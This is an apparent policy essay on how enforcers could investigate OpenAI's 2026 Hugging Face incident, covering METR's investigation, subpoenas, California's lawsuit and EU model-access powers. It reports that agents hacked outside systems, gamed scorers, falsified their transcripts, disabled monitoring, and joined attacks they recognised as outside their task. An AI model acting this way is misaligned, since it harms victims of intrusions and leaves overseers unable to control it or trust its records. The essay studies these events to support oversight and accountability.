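OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood contributed only its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR alongside two METR employees. The three published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

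METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers valued that use at about $400,000. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, so they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August.

The two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI investigated and responded properly. An enforcer would care most about these excluded subjects, because they bear on whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework.

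Within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. They also couldn't question the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to find out what else it would have done.

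OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The researchers' private report contained over 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the published text that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and its researchers acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this concern had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A state that used the report against OpenAI might lose little, because any bias probably ran in the company's favour. If OpenAI relied on the report in its defence, the state would have an obvious reason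 to challenge it.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the sole external investigation of the breach. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, check its key findings, but it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

### Were the records complete?

The investigators' most useful work for an enforcer may be their test of whether OpenAI had given them everything. By the end of their first visit, they had the full message board and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An agent that posted on the board should have a transcript showing the post, so the investigators could check the board against the transcripts.

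The researchers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

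Wijk and colleagues had already sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a fuller dataset on 3 August, marked as optional. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take substantial time. After the 30% estimate, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. These were selected by a simple search for any agent that had touched the board. The researchers then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent in the set. Because many transcripts still had gaps, they concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

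The researchers learned only on their third visit, from the extra data, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by recording commands or results that weren't real. They found falsified parts in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they caught were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have described those transcripts without warning that parts of them were false.

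An enforcer could run the same check on any two sets of records that should match, such as a traffic log and a list of customer complaints. The check cannot reveal activity missing from both sets. For example, some agents passed files to each other through outside services, which neither the board nor the matching exercise would fully capture.

The researchers also saw little from before the main attack. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the server that held an earlier message board, and it told them that this had erased the old messages. They saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that when it took the compromised server offline on 5 July, it "preserved its storage". Some of the earlier messages may therefore still exist, and an enforcer should ask for them.

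Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

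This weakness matters more for claims about how often agents did something than for claims about a single event. A person can check one message, or when an agent first used a stolen password, but a claim that agents "rarely" tried to deceive humans is hard to check because it depends on what the model did or didn't flag across 1,300 transcripts. An enforcer would be safer building a case on a few dozen records that a human expert has read in full.

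### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its report on the same day as the METR team, and it covers the weeks that their agreement had mostly left out. It describes several earlier signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
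- On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the server that supplied their software. Staff investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it.
- On 7 July, after applying fixes, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Because OpenAI itself published the warnings and their dates, an enforcer would have very strong evidence that they occurred.

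The two accounts agree on the main dates, the leading role of the research model and the importance of impossible tasks. Some ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved as intended, and the agents stuck on those were the ones that looked for ways to cheat. The METR team and OpenAI also both found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive humans rather than automated checks. The METR team had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, but OpenAI had seen the METR team's report and drew on it. Both also worked from OpenAI's records, so their agreement doesn't show that the records are right.

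Hugging Face is a better check, since it kept its own records. On 20 July it told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. It also reported cutting off the intruder on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. But a victim's records cannot show what the intruder was thinking. In the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it anyway. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which wrote after Hugging Face published its analysis that the models might not even have considered what they did to be cheating.

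OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but the METR team thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This disagreement over motive would matter little to an enforcer who only has to show that a safeguard failed.

The difference over falsified records could matter more, because it bears on whether OpenAI had to report the tampering under SB 53. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while the METR team found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log. Goyal and colleagues write that the breach did not trigger the law's reporting duty, because the definition of an incident is narrow and leaves out behaviour in evaluations. An attorney general could argue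 that the exception for evaluations doesn't cover the falsified transcripts, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not falsification. The state would still have to prove that the tampering increased catastrophic risk, and a few obvious experiments are weak evidence of that.

### When only the developer knows

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, so outsiders knew the date and the victim before OpenAI had said anything. Enforcers can't count on a victim detecting a breach that quickly. Goyal and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents also breached Australian government websites. That case involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government reportedly learned of the access from OpenAI months later.

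If a victim doesn't notice a breach, the developer effectively decides when any investigation begins. Many organisations delete their access logs after a few months, so if the developer reports the breach late, it may hold the only remaining record. The victim then can't confirm which files the agents opened or whether they came back, and an outside expert has nothing to compare with the developer's account. An enforcer who receives a late notice should ask the victim to save its logs the same day, before disputing anything with the developer.

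### From a reconstruction to a case

After the Hugging Face investigations, no one can seriously dispute the order of events or the approximate scale of the attack. OpenAI is unlikely to deny in court what it has already published, and whether 650 or 750 agents took part would not change the outcome. The warnings in May, June and early July are almost as well established.

It is much less clear what the people in charge knew. OpenAI wrote that the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". That statement doesn't cover the managers who ran the tests or the executives above them. It also fits poorly with the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's own responders identified the message board. Either the responders did not pass this on or somebody senior failed to see why it mattered, and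 a court could view those two failures very differently.

Early on 12 July, about a day and a half before Hugging Face shut the agents out, a large share of them stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but they suspected that something external had shut the agents down. It may have been a routine technical limit. But if an employee stopped them, somebody at OpenAI may have noticed a problem a week before the alert that the company says led to its response.

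METR has said that a full investigation would cover the causes in training and whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It said this could take weeks or months and would need deep access. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The commenter wrote that legislators should consider requiring this for serious incidents if companies would not agree to it.

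More technical access would not answer every question, however. California's suit alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is central to that claim. Both reports give the date, but neither identifies who approved the restart or what that person had been told about the previous ten days. Those details are more likely to be in emails, meeting notes and staff memories than in an agent's transcript.

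## Subpoenaed records and insiders

Before it sues, an enforcer can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents, written answers or sworn testimony. It does not have to wait for a developer to publish its emails or invite outsiders in. California's attorney general can issue a subpoena in any matter his office may investigate, without proof of a breach. In 1950 the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law, and California's courts take a similar view.

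A subpoena suits an office with few technologists because the company does the initial search for records. But the office still has to describe records it has never seen, and a small mistake in wording can exclude important ones. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July 2026. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that it did not intend to release. The error is harmless in a press release, but a subpoena limited to "released models" would have let OpenAI withhold records about the most important one.

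### What a developer can withhold

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails a company lawyer that a safety filter was off on 1 March, the company can withhold the email, but it still has to answer truthfully if the state asks whether the filter was off. Sending a lawyer a copy of a configuration log doesn't make the log privileged.

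Investigations after an incident cause harder disputes. OpenAI wrote that it had CrowdStrike check its key findings and suggest improvements to its technology and procedures. If lawyers directed that work, OpenAI could argue that the work is privileged. That argument failed for Capital One, whose lawyers brought in a security company after a data breach in 2019. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the security company's report because the bank would have commissioned much the same work for business reasons anyway. A California court would apply the state's own privilege law and could decide differently.

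A developer can also claim that its training methods or monitoring design are trade secrets. In California this claim fails if secrecy would conceal a fraud or otherwise cause injustice, and a judge can often order disclosure while limiting who sees the material. Trade secrecy is therefore more useful for delaying disclosure and redacting records than for refusing to hand them over.

The remaining objection is to scope, since a demand for "all records relating to safety" is easy to attack as vague and burdensome. Asking only for the network settings of one test environment between 26 May and 20 July makes that objection much harder to sustain, but a lawyer can write such a demand only after learning that the environment existed and why those dates matter. OpenAI's own report supplied that information for the Hugging Face attack.

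If a company refuses a subpoena or answers it incompletely, the attorney general must petition a judge, who orders the company to explain why it should not comply. The judge considers whether the office had authority to investigate, whether the demand was clear enough, and whether the records are reasonably relevant. A state can usually meet these tests, and the judge can apply them without knowing how a model works. But a determined company can appeal and may withhold records for months. If it disobeys a final order, it is in contempt of court.

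### People v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The filing is 31 pages long, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

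The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger to a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

The state can prove a misleading statement by comparing what OpenAI told the public about monitoring and isolated test environments with what happened. Expert disagreement will matter much more for the nuisance claim, which is closer to a duty of outcome, because the court will have to judge how dangerous the testing was and whether that danger was unreasonable.

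The state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, penalties would total only $400,000. The state could claim far more by counting each misled customer as a violation, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more. Florida has asked for an especially strict order. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), its attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

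### Where the allegations come from

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge. The Florida Attorney General was more explicit in a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. Such wording is routine, but here it also describes the states' position fairly well, because most of what they know came from OpenAI.

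| California's allegation | Main known evidence | What the state still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | OpenAI's report, the METR team's report and Hugging Face's own records | Very little |
| OpenAI tested models without the protections it uses in public releases | OpenAI's report | Who decided this, and what they expected the test environment to contain |
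| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape | The timeline in OpenAI's report | What managers knew before testing resumed |
| Agents entered foreign government databases | OpenAI's notices and the Australian government's announcement | The victims' own access logs |
| Agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's disclosure in October | How often this happened, and with which models |
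| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office | A definition, and the details of each case |
| OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety | No public source identified | Testimony or internal messages |

OpenAI can answer the allegation about missing protections by pointing out that evaluators often remove safeguards on purpose, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The state has a better argument about the test environment and the monitoring, which should have contained a model without those safeguards. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

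The admission about the 80 cases is the most valuable evidence the state's investigation has produced so far. KPBS, citing the state, reported that the figure is higher than any that OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But the admission is easy to overstate. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office referred to "at least 80 cyber incidents", while the admission in the complaint concerns loss of control during testing. As IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

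Other counts differ because they measure different things. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of incidents. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists categories from OpenAI's review, from bypassing access controls to "agent spam", such as using public wiki pages as message boards. To use the figure of 80 in court, the state needs to know which of these OpenAI counted.

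OpenAI's labels have also changed. The company wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue" and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. If the state subpoenas only records of "security incidents", the company may leave out episodes it has filed under misalignment. The state would do better to describe the conduct, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it.

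### A disputed answer to the subpoenas

California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations.

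OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report and its notices to affected organisations, and said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. His quoted remarks don't explain the redactions. The remark about other labs may not help OpenAI much, since a problem known across the industry is harder to call unforeseeable. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

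No court has decided whether OpenAI's answers were adequate. Companies often answer large subpoenas in instalments, and Bonta sued within about two months of serving his. But OpenAI must have some record of the incidents if it could count more than 80 of them, and producing that record should not take months.

The state may not need OpenAI to remove the redactions. If the "external communications" are the notices that OpenAI sent to affected organisations, each recipient has a full copy. OpenAI generally does not name the recipients but leaves them free to identify themselves. An enforcer could ask those organisations for both the notices and their own logs.

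Reports on the suit do not mention a petition to enforce the subpoenas. The suit gives the state another way to get the same records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question the other's witnesses under oath. However, OpenAI can first ask the court to dismiss the case. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter later that week. OpenAI does not appear to have filed an answer or a motion by early December, and no ruling has emerged.

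### Why the suit rests on general law

The state does not appear to rely on SB 53, although it looks like the obvious basis for this case. The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The Unfair Competition Law lets a state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, so the state could in principle use it to bring a claim based on SB 53. However, neither the opening paragraphs of the complaint nor IBTimes UK's summary of the claims mentions SB 53.

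The allegation about unauthorised access could instead be brought under California's computer-crime statute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, combined that statute with the Unfair Competition Law in its own suit over the attack, the National Law Review reported. The statute covers people who knowingly access a computer without permission, so OpenAI can reply that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. The nonprofit argues that developers can't escape responsibility "just by claiming that 'an AI did it.'" A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts when no employee ordered the access.

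SB 53 may have been a poor fit because, as Goyal and colleagues argue, the attack fell outside its definition of a "critical safety incident". Apart from a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, the definition covers three situations:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
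- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the state could argue only that the agents deceived OpenAI. The same is true of the 80 cases unless one of them injured somebody. A developer can therefore lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to report any of the incidents under SB 53.

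The behavior OpenAI disclosed in October may fit the definition better than the attack does. The company reported that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents actually deceived the developer and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

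A deception claim is also easier to prove under general law. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove intent or financial loss.

Other states have used consumer law too. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, note that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. But general law has no specific rule on isolating test agents, so California has to show that OpenAI promised such isolation, or persuade the court that testing without it was unreasonable.

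### Searching 50 petabytes

OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for unintended activity by its agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Copying that much data over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take about 15 months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI expected its review to last months and cost more than $500,000 a day.

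Even OpenAI has trouble finding things in its data. In a post about an internal search tool, OpenAI said its data platform holds over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. Many of the tables look alike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*, so OpenAI built an AI agent that reads the code behind each table to work out what it contains. The agents' logs may be stored elsewhere, but an investigator who received the tables without the code or the staff who wrote it would probably struggle to interpret them.

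OpenAI could search its systems fastest because it has the tools and is already looking, but it would then also decide what counts as a result. The state could instead send contractors to search OpenAI's systems, or ask the court to appoint a neutral referee to supervise OpenAI's search. Either way, the investigators should first ask for a few short documents: the list of incidents, a description of each dataset, the search terms OpenAI used, and its schedule for deleting logs. They could then test the results against a random sample, as METR's researchers did with the agents' messages.

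OpenAI could object that a search of this size is too burdensome. The objection is reasonable if the state demands a new search of everything, but weak if the state wants results OpenAI already has. OpenAI might then argue that the results are privileged because its lawyers directed the review, but it could hardly claim privilege over findings it had already sent to more than 100 outside organisations.

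An investigator also can't assume that a month without alerts had no incidents. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If agents can suppress alerts, the alert log will be least reliable in the cases that matter most. Checking the log against network traffic that the agents could not edit would be safer.

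### When records disappear

A company has to keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's duty had probably begun by 21 July, when it disclosed its role. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's 24 August release announcing a subpoena, should have removed any remaining doubt. An enforcer can make the duty clearer by sending a letter that names the systems of interest and asks the company to suspend automatic deletion. It can send that letter long before it knows enough to draft a good subpoena.

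Notice came late in at least one case besides the Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's agents also entered a New South Wales government website in June, but that OpenAI discovered this only on 29 September. An agency that keeps access logs for 90 days would have deleted its last June entries the day before.

If a company destroys records that it had a duty to keep, a California judge can fine it, stop it from presenting evidence on the point, or treat a disputed fact as proved, such as that a filter was off. But California judges generally can't penalize a company for losing electronic records through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. Federal courts reserve their harshest sanctions for a party that meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. To benefit from a missing log, the state therefore has to find out when the company deleted it and whether anyone could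 have stopped the deletion.

### Fines for a bad answer in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently fail to answer a formal request for information, or give an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. The maximum fine is the same as for a breach of the safety duties. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it would be 3% of turnover, or €600 million.

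In California, the usual remedy for an inadequate answer is a court order to give a better one. The Commission can fine a developer without a judge's approval, and a developer that objects then has to challenge the decision in court. This power should make developers more careful, particularly because an inadequate answer can be a breach even if the model was safe.

The Commission has previously punished a company under merger law for giving a false technical answer. In 2014 Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably and automatically match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to Facebook profiles. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this, and it fined the company €110 million in 2017. It could prove its case from what the staff knew,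 without building a matching system.

A developer would still have some protection. In competition cases, the EU courts don't let the Commission force a company to admit a breach, though the company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents. The courts also don't extend legal privilege to advice from a company's in-house lawyers. If they apply that rule under the AI Act, the Commission could read internal legal emails that an American attorney general could not.

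### What an insider can add

Regulators need to know which records to subpoena, and an insider can tell them. An engineer may know which dashboard showed that a filter was off, or which chat channel staff used on the night of an incident. In the Hugging Face case, an employee could identify who approved restarting the tests, which no test of the model could reveal.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, so the law can protect one who turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal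 reporting channel.

An engineer who maintains the filter but isn't responsible for assessing risk might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap, because it protects nearly any employee who tells the government about a suspected breach of any law. That could matter for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which may not have breached SB 53.

Employees who talk to campaign groups or journalists take a bigger risk. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, two groups that had criticised it, and demanded their communications with former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were connected to the company's litigation with Elon Musk, while Encode's Nathan Calvin called them intimidation. Whatever the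 motive, OpenAI's lawyers could have obtained messages that an employee had sent to either group in confidence.

California now alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, though some evidence suggests otherwise. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of OpenAI's disclosures, wrote in September that the company had allowed employees to be "remarkably loud". In 2025 Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas while still working there. But a few outspoken employees may not be typical, so their example doesn't show whether others kept quiet.

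An enforcer can also compel testimony from insiders who don't volunteer. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified at the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested that model releases be delayed. He added that its requests for more information had caused other delays. A tester with full access to the models could not have discovered this. Yet Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that details of when and why the committee intervened are missing. An enforcer would need the committee's minutes to find out which models were involved and what worried its members.

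One person's account has other limits. An engineer on one team may not know that another team fixed the problem, and a former employee may have a grudge or misremember a date. Some statements are too general to prove a breach. In its complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the near term. They may be right, but their warning is a judgement about the future and can't prove what OpenAI did in July.

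An enforcer can get more from an insider's account by using it to request specific records, then building the case on those records. It also has to be careful with documents the insider brings. Federal trade-secret law protects a person who gives secrets to a government official in confidence solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but it does not remove the company's legal privilege. If the documents include emails with the company's lawyers and an investigator on the case reads them, the company may ask the court to remove that investigator.

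## Legal powers to test a model and appoint experts

Records and insiders can show what a developer's staff did, but sometimes an enforcer has to examine the model itself. The European Commission has an express power to order a developer to give it access to a model, which the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois lack. The Commission's power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By early December the Commission had apparently not used it.

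### From a question to an access decision

Under the consolidated text of *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model for two purposes. It can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control, without requesting documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

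A developer that wants to resist a test would probably start by challenging its stated purpose. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Commission should have access to a model only as a last resort. Article 92 requires something close to that for a compliance check, so a developer could argue that the AI Office had not yet got all it could from documents. That argument is much weaker against an investigation of systemic risk, so an enforcer that can honestly state either purpose would be safer citing systemic risk.

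Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. An office with few technologists could use this dialogue to find out which versions of the model exist and what to ask for.

The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. It has to give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under this regulation, the decision has to specify the technical means and conditions of access, which can include:

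- the programming interface that customers use
- internal access, of the kind a developer's own staff have
- the source code
- the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model

Under the regulation, the Commission can request all the access that the developer's employees have, and its access is "not limited to" that. A developer therefore can't reduce the Commission's access by restricting its own staff. The Commission can prove much more with some levels of access than with others, but it may order only a level appropriate to the objectives of its evaluation.

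The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum requirements for the speed and volume of access. A developer that allowed ten requests an hour would technically have given access, but it would be too slow for an evaluator to make hundreds of attempts at a task. The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation.

It is less clear whether a safety filter counts as such a constraint. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the Commission to state that its access covers versions of the model without safeguards as well as the version on sale. Uuk was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The final text doesn't mention versions without safeguards. The Commission could still argue that a filter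 which blocks dangerous answers impedes any test of whether the model can produce them. The Commission would be wise to specify in the decision which version it wants.

If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it but has no power under Article 92 to seize the model. The maximum fine for refusing is the same as for the breach the developer might be hiding. Delay does little to help the developer, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and each request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

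### Switching off the developer's logs

The Commission can require a developer to disable any logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk supported this rule because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

CCIA Europe objected that developers need logs to protect their models, and that the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity. It suggested controlled test environments instead. The attack on Hugging Face three months later strengthened this objection, because investigators could reconstruct the attack only from transcripts that OpenAI had kept. If the Commission ran a hacking test with logging off and an agent escaped, the developer might not be able to trace what the agent did.

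Switching off logs also leaves no second record of the test. If the developer later disputes a result, it can point out that only the Commission knows which prompts the testers used. The Commission can reduce both problems by recording everything itself and leaving on any logs that monitor the model's connections to the outside world.

### Who runs the test

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and choose from the applicants, or use the call to build a standing list for later appointments. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or buy the work through EU procurement. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a call for these experts yet.

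The AI Office has already used procurement for related work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender for technical help with monitoring compliance. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won one of the six lots, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. Much of that work doesn't require special access to a model, so the Commission could have a test ready before it orders a developer to provide access.

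The Commission announced the appointment of the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Commission's call for applicants required a PhD or equivalent experience. Appointing panel members is the quickest option, since the Commission has already vetted them.

CCIA Europe questioned the panel members' impartiality, because the panel's job includes alerting the AI Office to risks. A member who has helped raise an alarm about a model may be inclined to confirm it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires the Commission to consider whether testing a model would bias a member's current panel work and, if so, to relieve the member of that work. It doesn't require the Commission to consider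 whether the panel work would bias the test.

### Independence, secrecy and objections

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has tested models for it before, though the regulation doesn't specify whether that counts for or against the expert. The expert must declare any conflicts of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

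The 12-month period is a factor to weigh and does not automatically disqualify an expert. An engineer who left Anthropic six months ago could in principle test an OpenAI model if the Commission were satisfied that the engineer was independent.

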